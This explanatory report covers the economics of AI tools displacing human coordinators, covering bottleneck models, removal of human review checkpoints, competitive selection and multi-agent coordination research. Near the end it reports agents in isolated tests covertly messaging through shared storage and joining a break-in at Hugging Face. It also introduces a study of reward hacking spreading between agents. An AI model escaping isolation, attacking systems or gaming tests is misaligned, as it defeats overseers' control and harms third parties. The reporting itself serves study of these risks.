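*Y* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*h*)

Suppose output is *Y* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*h*), where *a* is the productivity of the AI tools and *h* is human coordination. If both are 1, output is 1. If the tools become ten times more productive and coordination stays the same, output rises only to 2 / (0.1 + 1) = 1.82. With infinitely productive tools, it would be 2.

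Suppose each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output. The person who coordinates the tools then receives a share *a*/(*a* + *h*) of income. If *h* stays at 1 and the tools improve tenfold, raising *a* from 1 to 10, that share rises from 50% to 91%. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes the general point in his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) that bottlenecks earn high returns because they are scarce.

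Those high returns are also a reason to replace the person. Another tenfold improvement in the tools, from 10 to 100, would raise output from 1.82 to 1.98. A machine coordinator that raised *h* from 1 to 10 would raise output to 10, a gain about 50 times as large. Even a machine 20% better than the person would raise output to 2.14, more than the person could achieve with infinitely productive tools.

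The firm would also gain from software that helps the analyst coordinate more work. If the analyst could handle 50% more, output would rise to 2.61, a larger gain than any improvement in the five tools could bring. This is a good reason to invest in test suites like Bun's. But a person who still has to read and decide probably couldn't keep up with AI tools that improve every few months.

All these results depend on the elasticity, σ. The general formula is

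*Y* = (½*a*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*h*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

and with *h* = 1 it gives:

| Elasticity | Output with *a* = 10 | Output with infinite *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit |

(When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *a* × *h*.) Raising both inputs to 10 gives an output of 10 in every row. The gain from replacing the person is therefore greatest when the elasticity is low, which is also when the person's work is most essential.

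There is no good estimate of this elasticity for human coordination and AI tools. A team can be short of human attention and still prefer to lose some people rather than all its agents. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. That answer fits the formula with an elasticity of one half. If losing the agents means that *a* falls from 10 to 1, output drops from 1.82 to 1. Losing 40% of the people instead reduces it to 1.13.

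### Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the whole US economy. In their model, output depends on a large set of essential tasks, with an elasticity of 0.3 between them. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

output of a task = machine productivity × machines + human productivity × workers

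A firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person. At that point the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterward, because machines improve faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because most studies of how easily capital replaces labor find elasticities below one. One review gives a mean of 0.3, and two recent studies give values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits because the estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks. They also cite computers as evidence. When something essential becomes very cheap, the economy can use far more of it and still spend less on it. Chips have improved enormously since 2000, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%.

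Their estimate of how fast machines have improved depends on the assumption that the tasks firms automate next are, on average, at least as costly in labor as the tasks people still do. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, and the reverse. To estimate how many tasks firms had already automated, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was over the decades, a step they call "heroic".

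By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machine productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity at the same kind of work. If firms had kept using machines only for the tasks they had automated by 1950, while the machines themselves kept improving, at least 87% of the growth in productivity since then would not have happened. (Productivity here means *total factor productivity*, the output that extra workers and equipment don't explain.)

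The estimates are fragile. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6-point minimum would fall to 0.1. The March 2026 draft also includes a warning that its numbers may change, and they have already changed since February, when Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, put automation's share of past growth at around half.

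The model also shows how little the economy gains when only some tasks become free. If tasks that account for a share *s* of total costs become infinitely productive, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

When *s* and σ are both one half, the limit is 2, as in the earlier example. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work that people could do at a computer accounts for about a third. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth, because the economy would still need people to do everything else. An orchestrator that transforms a single consultancy might therefore have a small effect on the whole economy.

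To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, the extra output pays for research, and the research improves the machines. They run the model once with machines improving at the rate seen across private business, and once at the rate seen in the computer industry. In both cases, they assume people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

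| | Private business pace | Computer industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| If some tasks always need people | growth eventually falls toward 0.5% | growth eventually falls toward 0.5% |
| If machines take over every task | growth explodes, but looks no different for 75 years | income becomes infinite before 2060 |

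At the private business pace, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. Infinite income is a product of the equations, which leave out limits such as energy and land. The useful result, from comparing the last two rows, is that even at the faster pace, income explodes only if machines take over the last essential tasks.

### The critics' case

Critics mostly accept that bottlenecks limit output, but they doubt that the elasticity is as low as 0.3 and that the last human tasks will be slow to automate. With the same formula, infinitely productive cognitive work multiplies output by 1.5 if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 3.4 if it is 0.75.

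Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that research in the model improves machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where improvements are most profitable. The two-input example supports him, since improving the coordinator was worth about 50 times as much as improving the tools. He also thinks the model should include AI that improves AI, and digital workers, which could add to the supply of labor much faster than the human population grows. He suspects that people and machines often do a bottleneck task together, in which case better machines would speed up the human part too.

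Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them. Some of the changes may also matter less than they seem to. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely within a task, so digital workers would remove the bottleneck only if they could do the tasks machines do worst. The main dispute is over how soon they will be able to.

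Jones and Tonetti base their answer on the past. Between 1950 and 2023, the share of private-business tasks done by people fell from 67% to 19%, shrinking by about a third every 25 years. If that pace continued, people would still do about 8% of tasks in 2075. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, thinks that general-purpose AI has broken this pattern, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 would barely show it. The draft that Bayesian Investor discusses uses an elasticity of 0.2, and in its fastest scenario growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30%, because AI and robots would surpass people at every task that growth depends on by about 2030. Once no essential task needs a person, human labor no longer limits output, whatever the elasticity.

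The evidence for this is METR's rising time horizons and progress in robotics. Time horizons are good evidence that AI is improving quickly at well-defined computer work. They are weaker evidence about messy work inside companies, where Naam found much shorter tasks, and they provide little evidence about rewiring a building. The critics are probably right that a forecast based on the years before 2023 is too slow for cognitive work, but their case for 30% growth depends much more on robots.

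### How long coordination will stay a human task

Integration work happens mostly on a computer, so a human coordinator could lose the role long before robots can rewire buildings. Jones and Tonetti list negotiating a delicate business deal and caring for a confused patient at night among the tasks that people will probably do for decades. Deciding whether to tell a client to stay out of Poland has something in common with the negotiation, unlike moving a data table from the cleaning tool to the analysis tool. If firms continue to automate tasks with high labor costs first, expensive coordination is a likely target as soon as machines can do it.

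People may keep the job of deciding what to work on for longer. In the working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. OpenAI's recent experience partly supports him. According to Infobae, the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay better at coming up with ideas for long.

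A society could also reserve coordination for people permanently. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations at the private business pace, leaving 3% of tasks to people forever makes no visible difference to growth for 75 years. But those 3% are the tasks that machines do worst. Reserving a task that machines could do well would reduce output from the day they could do it, and by more each year as they improved.

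## How firms remove human checkpoints from a workflow

A firm can take most of the coordination away from an analyst, without deciding to replace the analyst, just by no longer asking for a review after every step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models when this saves human time. In the model, the firm removes the checkpoints between AI steps but keeps the one at the end, and it may even give AI a step that a person would do better.

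### Manual, augmented and automated steps

The model treats production as a fixed series of steps, all of which the firm must complete. A person does a *manual* step without AI. In an *augmented* step, AI does the work and a person reviews the result before it goes any further. (This is narrower than augmentation in the experiments, where the term meant that a team beats a person working alone.) In an *automated* step, AI does the work and the result goes into another AI step without review.

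An *AI chain* is a series of AI steps in which a person reviews only the last result. For example, a data scientist might define a business question by hand, then ask AI to fetch the data, analyze it and draft a report. The scientist reads the draft without seeing the intermediate results, then presents the findings in person.

Suppose a person needs *t* minutes to request and review one attempt at a step, and AI succeeds with probability *q*. The person keeps asking until an attempt succeeds, which takes 1/*q* attempts on average, so the step costs *t*/*q* minutes. An attempt at a chain succeeds only if every step in it does:

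human time for a chain = *t* of the last step / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

The person therefore spends the same time reviewing each attempt, whether the chain has three steps or ten. The only drawback of adding a step is that it makes the attempt more likely to fail.

### The market report as a chain

The cargo-bike report includes finding the sales figures, putting them in one table and estimating the size of the market. Suppose AI succeeds at each of these steps with probability *q*, and the analyst needs ten minutes to request and review each attempt, whether it covers one step or all three. Reviewing each step separately takes 3 × 10/*q* minutes on average, while having AI do all three before a single review takes 10/*q*³.

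| AI's success rate per step | Three separate reviews | One chain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 57.7% | 52 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 80% | 37.5 minutes | 19.5 minutes |
| 95% | 31.6 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| 99% | 30.3 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

When the AI is unreliable, reviewing each of the three steps separately is cheaper than chaining them and reviewing only the final result, because the analyst catches a failure before wasting time on the later steps. Chaining all three becomes cheaper once the AI's success rate on each step exceeds 57.7%. If the firm can also chain two steps and review the other separately, it will remove one checkpoint when the success rate reaches 50% and another at 61.8%.

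At the switch, both arrangements take the analyst 52 minutes. At 57% reliability, the analyst reads the raw sales figures, the table and the estimate, but at 58%, the analyst reads only estimates. One more percentage point of reliability saves about 0.9 minutes just below the switch and 2.7 minutes just above it.

Demirer and colleagues call these switching points *reorganization thresholds*. In their two-step example, AI quality runs from 0 to 1. The firm uses no AI below 0.5, gives AI the easier step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and chains both steps above that. Human time falls from 14 units to 10.3 over the long middle range, then to 4 over the short final one. A manager watching the middle range could easily conclude that better models hardly matter. Peyman Shahidi, one of Demirer's co-authors, adds in Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* that the costs of adopting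 AI outweigh the gains until a firm reaches such a threshold, although their model does not include adoption costs.

Firms remove the checkpoints where integration work happens. The analyst still divides the job before the chain starts and decides what to do with the estimate at the end, but by then the tools have already chosen between the two conflicting sales figures. The analyst keeps the same job title but now approves the result instead of coordinating the work.

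Checkpoints also become rarer as AI improves. Suppose a long workflow of identical steps is divided into chains of *n* steps, the AI succeeds at each step with probability *q*, and each attempt at a chain takes *t* of human time. The human time per step is then *t*/(*n* × *q*ⁿ), which is lowest when *n* is about −1/ln *q*. This chain length is nine or ten steps if the AI succeeds at 90% of steps, and about 100 if it succeeds at 99%. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth therefore removes about nine in ten of the remaining checkpoints.

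### Why AI may get a step that people do better

Economists usually expect a firm to give each step to whoever can do it at the lower cost, but this rule doesn't hold for chains. Demirer and colleagues give the following example, in arbitrary units of time.

| Step | Human time without AI | Human time per AI attempt | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
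| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm looks at each step separately, it will leave the first two to a person, because using AI would take 26.3 units of human time on step 1 and 11.7 on step 2. It will give only step 3 to AI, for a total of 35.4 units. Chaining all three steps with AI takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 units.

The firm gives step 2 to AI to connect the steps before and after it. AI fails at step 2 in 70% of attempts, and doing the step by hand would take about half as much human time as using AI. But if a person did it, they would have to take over the result of step 1 and check it, which would interrupt the chain.

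Most of the saving comes from step 1. Reviewing AI's work there takes as long as doing the work, so AI saves no time if someone has to review its output. Inside the chain, nobody reviews that output. The example therefore assumes that a four-unit review of step 3 will expose mistakes that would have taken 25 units to check for at their source.

The order of the steps matters too. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If they alternate, the plan that requires the least human time uses no AI and takes 28 units. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the firm can chain them, and the total falls to 24.2. Burnham compares lecturers, who prepare much of their material in advance, with tutors, who respond to a student from moment to moment. Their tasks are similar, but tutoring offers fewer opportunities to chain steps.

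This gives firms a reason to rearrange work so that people don't interrupt it. If the analyst normally calls the client halfway through the report to ask about factories, the consultancy can move the call to the start and put the answer in the instructions. The chain gets longer, but the analyst loses the chance to ask about anything that turns up later.

### Evidence from existing jobs

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions: that AI steps come in unbroken runs, that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighboring ones, and that firms use AI less when the steps that suit it are scattered.

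Their larger dataset is O\*NET, a US government catalogue of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. Human raters had already judged which tasks a language model could speed up substantially, and data from Anthropic showed which tasks people used Claude for. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in working order, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini order them. They also used a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement and order management, in which practitioners had recorded the order of 13,482 steps. This catalogue has no information about AI, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task. Many steps had no good match, and only 4% received a label for AI use, compared with 13% in O\*NET.

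Runs of AI steps averaged 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than when the steps were shuffled at random, but the runs were still very short. An average of 1.45 means that more than half of the runs contain a single step, which a human always reviews in the model.

To test whether neighboring tasks matter, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. After adjusting for differences between types of occupation or activity, they found that AI was about four to six percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after. Tasks two places away made no clear difference. They could not repeat this test on the business processes, which had too few comparable steps.

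Among business processes with the same share of suitable steps, those whose suitable steps were one standard deviation more scattered had a share of AI-executed steps that was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. The O\*NET data showed no clear effect. The researchers suggest that the order of steps, which a language model guessed, is too imprecise to reveal one. That is plausible, but it means the finding depends on the dataset with poorer information about AI.

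These are correlations, as Demirer and colleagues stress, and neighboring tasks may resemble each other in ways the controls miss. A bigger problem for studying human checkpoints is that none of the data records whether a person reviewed anything between two AI steps. If someone asks Claude to clean a table, checks it carefully and then asks for a chart, that still counts as a run of two AI steps. The tests are decent evidence that AI work clusters, but they don't show that firms have stopped reviewing work between AI steps.

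### What a missed error costs

The model assumes that whoever reviews the final result will notice any earlier error. The experiments with radiologists, recruiters and software testers make this doubtful even when the error is in plain view, and an earlier error may not be visible in the final result at all. For example, a reviewer can't tell from an estimate of €160 million that some of the bikes were leased.

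Suppose a review right after a step catches 80% of that step's errors. In a chain, the final review catches 80% of errors from the estimate but only 30% of those from the search and the cleaning. The analyst's time costs €1 a minute, and each review still takes ten minutes.

| AI's success rate per step | Reports with an error after three reviews | Reports with an error after one final review | Cost per error above which three reviews are cheaper |
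|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.1% | 7.9% | €420 |
| 99% | 0.6% | 1.6% | €2,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.16% | €20,000 |

The chain saves about 20 minutes in every row. At 95%, it also lets through an extra error in about one report out of 20, so the checkpoints are worth keeping if an error costs more than €420. An error in a report that might lead a company to expand into Poland could easily cost more than that. But the threshold rises tenfold each time AI's failure rate falls by 90%, so as AI improves, checkpoints remain worth keeping only where errors are very expensive.

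This result depends on the gap between 80% and 30%. If the final review also caught 80% of the early errors, both arrangements would let through the same number, and the middle checkpoints would have no value. A firm deciding which checkpoints to keep should therefore find out which errors become harder to see later, for example by planting a few in the sales figures.

The 30% may be optimistic. In a longer-run version of the model, the firm can also redesign jobs, and the person who reviews a chain needs only the skill to check its last step. The consultancy could save money by hiring someone who can judge a market estimate but has never worked with raw sales data, though that person would probably miss more of the early errors.

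Reviewing a long chain may also take longer than reviewing one step. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that chaining is still worthwhile as long as the extra review time is less than the time the added step would take on its own. In the market report, if each added step lengthens the final review by five minutes, the point at which a full chain becomes the better choice rises from 57.7% to 81.6%. If each adds ten minutes, the full chain never beats separate reviews.

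### Failures that repeat and failures that cost more

The formula multiplies the success rates because it assumes failures are independent, both between steps and between attempts. Either part of that assumption can be wrong, and the two errors have opposite effects.

If the same misunderstanding ruins all three steps, they tend to fail or succeed together. In the extreme case, a chain succeeds as often as a single step does, so it takes 10/*q* minutes instead of 10/*q*³ and always takes less time than three reviews. Chains do worse when a model fails a task on every attempt, as METR found GPT-5 does with some tasks. A coordinator who reviews each step can see which one the model can't do and do it by hand, but someone who sees only the final result can't tell where the chain failed.

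The model also assumes that a failed attempt wastes only the time spent requesting and reviewing it. This matters because the cheapest chains in a long workflow fail most of the time. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed in only 35% of attempts, and 100 steps at 99% all succeed in 37%. Demirer and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing to subscriptions, which let a firm use AI freely for a fixed fee. But if the firm pays for each use, and each step of the market report costs €5 to run, every failed chain wastes €15 of computing and the threshold for switching to a full chain rises from 57.7% to 74.5%.

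Some failures can't be fixed by retrying. If an agent emails the wrong figures to a client or deletes the only copy of a file, the damage is done before anyone reviews the result. A firm that uses chains for such work should put a checkpoint immediately before the action, wherever that falls in the workflow. For example, a chain can prepare the email, but a person should check it before it is sent.

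### When partial automation is cheaper

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that the cheapest long-run arrangement is often *partial automation*, in which AI does some of a task and a person does the rest.

In the paper's model, a firm pays for accuracy by training an existing computer-vision model further on its own examples. Each gain in accuracy costs more than the one before. Higher accuracy also saves wages, so the firm keeps improving the model until the next gain would cost more than it saves.

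To measure how much work AI saves, Li and colleagues use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*, then

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

A biologist identifying an animal from a photograph might start with 500 equally likely species, which gives an entropy of ln 500 = 6.2. If AI narrows the list to five equally likely species, ln 5 = 1.6 remains. The share of labor saved is

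(*H* at the start − *H* after AI) / (*H* at the start − *H* that the job tolerates)

If the job tolerates almost no uncertainty, AI has done about 74% of the work, and the biologist does the rest by choosing among five species. The main reason for measuring work this way is that psychologists have found that people's reaction times rise in proportion to entropy.

The researchers trained vision models in 80 configurations to see how quickly returns diminish. On a task with two possible answers, a small setup would save 80% of the labor, and a medium one with four times the data and 100 times the training computation would save 91%. On a task with 500 possible answers, the same expansion would raise the saving from 35% to 75%.

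They then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, using a survey of 3,778 people to find out how accurate workers need to be. The results depend almost entirely on how many firms share a system.

| Who shares each AI system | Pay saved by full automation | Pay saved by partial automation | Pay that still goes to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

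When each firm builds its own system, partial automation saves more than three times as much labor as full automation, but most vision work stays fully human because few firms are large enough to recover the cost of building any system. Sharing systems within a single industry group is enough to automate 96.7% of vision work, fully or partially. Li and colleagues regard sharing within industries as realistic in the near term and sharing across the whole economy as an upper bound. Their results therefore only weakly support the idea that partial automation will last.

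Language-model agents look much more like the shared case. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each train a model once and sell it to everyone, so when a better one comes out, a consultancy gets the extra accuracy without paying for the training. Li and colleagues expect their mechanism to apply to language models because these models also show diminishing returns to data and computation. Those diminishing returns give developers a reason to stop improving a model at some point, but they are a much weaker reason for a customer to keep people on a task.

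The vision tasks also differ from integration work because each has a fixed list of possible answers, while the analyst may have to decide that the client asked the wrong question. The person who remains under partial automation is not necessarily a coordinator. Someone choosing among five species is doing the leftover part of one task, without dividing, routing or reconciling anything.

Part of the argument still applies, because some costs are specific to each firm. To remove the analyst's middle checkpoints safely, the consultancy would have to write down what the analyst knows about Polish sales data, connect the tools to its client files and build automatic tests for mismatched definitions. Suppose this costs €50,000 and saves €20 of the analyst's time per report. The consultancy would recover the cost after 2,500 reports, so a small firm would keep the checkpoints and a very large one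 would not. If a software company did the work once and spread the cost over 100 consultancies, each would recover its share after only 25 reports.

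## Whether competition drives out firms coordinated by people

A consultancy can keep its checkpoints even after removing them would cost little. Its managers may believe that reports are better when an analyst has handled the figures, or they may want to keep their staff. According to the *selection argument*, such preferences make little difference in the long run, because firms that act on them lose customers to firms that don't.

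### The selection argument

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition pushes firms to replace people with agent AIs. In the essay, a tool AI only provides information, and people approve and carry out every action, while an agent AI acts for itself. If a person accounts for half of the delay in an automated trading system's decisions, then by Amdahl's law, faster software can at most double the system's speed. As the software improves, the firm gains more from replacing the person. Eventually, even a replacement that is worse in most ways will be worth having if it is faster or cheaper.

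Branwen also argues that agents will give better answers than tools. An agent can do whatever a tool does by limiting itself to answering questions, and it can also choose which data to collect next and when to stop. For the market report, a search tool returns two conflicting sales figures and does nothing more until the analyst responds, while an agent could look up how each figure is defined right away. The argument depends on the agent having learned when not to act.

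*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to the whole economy. It predicts that companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that hand over control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. AI has other advantages besides speed. A firm can copy an AI system in minutes but needs years to train an expert, and employing the expert also means paying payroll taxes and following labor laws. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes people less competitive even before AI can do the work.

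Voters could protect human roles by law, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

Competition can shift a market toward firms coordinated by AI even if managers at other firms don't change their minds. Suppose consultancies run by AI orchestrators have 5% of the market, and their sales grow 20% a year relative to everyone else's. They would have half the market in about 16 years, even if every other consultancy kept its analysts. At 50% a year, it would take about seven years.

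The argument holds only if AI-run firms are cheaper after paying for their mistakes and clients don't care who did the work. Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the change, but thinks "the pressure will always be there". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios such as Kulveit's, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped now, many human checkpoints would probably survive.

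### Competence and coordination

AI can get better at tasks without getting better at working in a team, a distinction the selection argument overlooks. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model the two kinds of improvement separately in *Organizing Intelligence*. All three work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI. They stress that their results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

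In the model, *competence* is skill at tasks such as coding or writing. It raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. *Coordination* is the ability to work with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. The paper's example has 14 people:

| Role | Number | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
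| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

For a firm of *m* workers with average coordination *c*,

output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

Here *L* is the firm's competence, which depends on its workers' average skills:

*L* = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

This is the bottleneck formula with an elasticity of one half, so a firm's weaker skill limits its competence. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks and so has a competence of 5. The second factor in the output formula is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The third is the loss from having more colleagues to coordinate with. Output per worker is highest at a size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, which is six people when *c* is 0.75.

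Three coders and three writers together produce about 83 units. Adding a coordinator, who can barely code or write, raises that to 91. At a price of 0.3 per unit, the extra output is worth about 2.5, and the coordinator earns 2.41.

Imas and colleagues then let firms run any number of copies of an AI system, at a cost of 1 each. Anyone who leaves these firms can earn 0.25 elsewhere.

| AI's abilities | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay | Who still works in these firms |
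|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 | Everyone |
| Average human competence and coordination | 2.90 | 1.30 | Everyone |
| Better than everyone at tasks, same coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 | Everyone |
| Coordination above 1, not the best at every task | At least 0.25 | 0.25 | All specialists, some coordinators |
| Coordination above 1, better than everyone at tasks | At least 0.25 | 0.25 | Specialists only |

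When AI only matches the average person, nobody loses a job, because teams that combine different human skills still outperform it. But firms can now copy AI workers, which lowers the price of what people produce, and the coordinator's pay falls to 1.30.

When AI becomes better than everyone at tasks, the coordinator overtakes the specialists. Coordinators now work with very productive AI copies, while the specialists move to a small niche market. The coordinator used to earn 42% less than a specialist and now earns 23% more. But 0.48 is still 80% less than the coordinator earned before AI. (The model measures pay against the cost of running an AI copy. Goods get cheaper too, so living standards fall by less than this.)

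The coordinator's advantage disappears when AI's coordination, *c*, passes 1. When *c* is below 1, the third factor in the formula shrinks as a firm grows. In a firm of 1,000 workers, this factor cuts output per worker by 78% if *c* is 0.78 but raises it by 15% if *c* is 1.02. Once *c* is above 1, a larger team always produces more per member, and a single giant AI firm supplies the large market. Specialists can still find work in the niche market, but coordinators start to lose their jobs because AI can work in large teams without their help.

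The ordering is more useful than the numbers, which depend on invented skills and prices. The human coordinator's relative position is strongest when AI is excellent at tasks but poor at teamwork, which is roughly how Imas and colleagues describe AI today. They think this helps explain the steady or rising demand for experienced managers. They also say that regulation, limited capacity and competition among AI providers would probably prevent a single giant firm from emerging.

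A more serious gap for the selection argument is that the model's firms produce more or less output but never have accidents or face lawsuits. The model therefore can't show whether clients would pay extra for human oversight.

### Gradual and sudden displacement

In the model, people can lose their jobs in two ways. Imas and colleagues show both by raising the pay available elsewhere to 1, equal to the cost of an AI copy.

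Gradual displacement happens inside firms that employ both people and AI. In the paper's example, AI coordinates almost as well as the human coordinators, and its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. One mixed firm starts with the equivalent of 4.58 specialists and steadily reduces that number to zero by the time AI's skills reach about 3.3.

*Sudden displacement* happens when AI-only firms undercut human-only ones. AI's task skills stay at 4, but its coordination improves from 0.80 to 0.85. By the formula, this raises the output of an AI firm of the best size by about 12%, from 12.2 to 13.7 per copy, just below the 13.8 per person that a balanced team of human specialists produces. Once coordination rises slightly above 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper, and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once.

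Displacement is gradual if teams that mix people and AI do better than all-human or all-AI teams, because firms can adjust the mix a little at a time. If unmixed teams do better, human-only firms survive intact until AI-only firms become cheaper, and displacement is then sudden. Better AI coordination can also move an economy from the gradual pattern to the sudden one.

The consultancy with one analyst and five tools is a mixed firm, so, going by the model, it would reduce its analysts' work gradually. It could also lose its clients to a new AI-only competitor, and it would see little warning of that in its own staffing figures.

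Imas and colleagues cite early evidence of both patterns. Startups built around AI have flatter hierarchies and employ 25% fewer people than other startups of the same age. On freelance platforms, where people mostly work alone and coordination matters least, earnings and the number of jobs fell after chatbots arrived. These findings are consistent with the model, but simpler explanations would fit them too.

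### How well AI agents coordinate

In most experiments, AI agents are still poor at working together. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes Google's tests of 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and competitors at the same time, a team with an AI orchestrator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse.

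For the market report, several agents could search for prices, regulations and sales figures at the same time, but someone has to decide what counts as a sale before anyone estimates the size of the market.

An orchestrator also limited the spread of mistakes. Teams whose agents worked separately and combined their answers at the end amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when an orchestrator assigned the work and combined the results. An orchestrator can therefore do part of the checking that supporters of human coordination expect a person to do.

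Larger teams do worse. *Silo-Bench* (2026) splits a problem's information among several agents and compares their success rate with that of one agent that has all of it:

coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

Teams of two lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's performance, and teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the harder problems. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a team from 10 agents to 20 raised total output by 82% for OpenAI's o3-mini but lowered it slightly for DeepSeek-R1. Members of human groups also contribute less each as the group grows, but *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds much greater losses when language models debate in groups of the same size.

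Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that the output of a team of AI agents grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team raises output by 39% to 60%. In their model, AI firms can grow without limit only if the power exceeds 1, and AI seems to be well short of that. They caution that the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is often why a firm uses several agents.

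The failures resemble a human coordinator's daily problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study of seven systems that run teams of agents. About 42% of failures came from poor specification, such as unclear roles, and 37% from agents that did not share information or made conflicting assumptions. Most of the rest came from poor checking or stopping too early.

These results protect the analyst less than they seem to, because a firm that removes the analyst can give the whole job to a single agent instead of a team. A Stanford study compared a single agent with five kinds of team, giving each the same amount of computation. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents*, the single agent was almost always the best option or as good as the best. Teams did better when the researchers deliberately corrupted the input text, because a single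 agent loses track of relevant information in long, messy material. A human coordinator is therefore safest on jobs that are too large or messy for one agent to keep track of, and there are fewer of these jobs as models improve.

Some of the failures are also easy to fix. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), pairs of agents did worse than single agents on problems that one agent could solve alone. Simple changes to the pairs' instructions fixed some of the failures, such as inventing facts that neither agent had stated. If better instructions are enough, agents' difficulty working together won't protect human coordinators for long.

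Agents can also coordinate well on something nobody wants. Imas and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a shared storage area and used it to exchange 70,000 messages. About 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A firm deciding whether to remove its human coordinators has to consider this risk as well as ordinary failures of teamwork.

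### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy one another's bad behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, and correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

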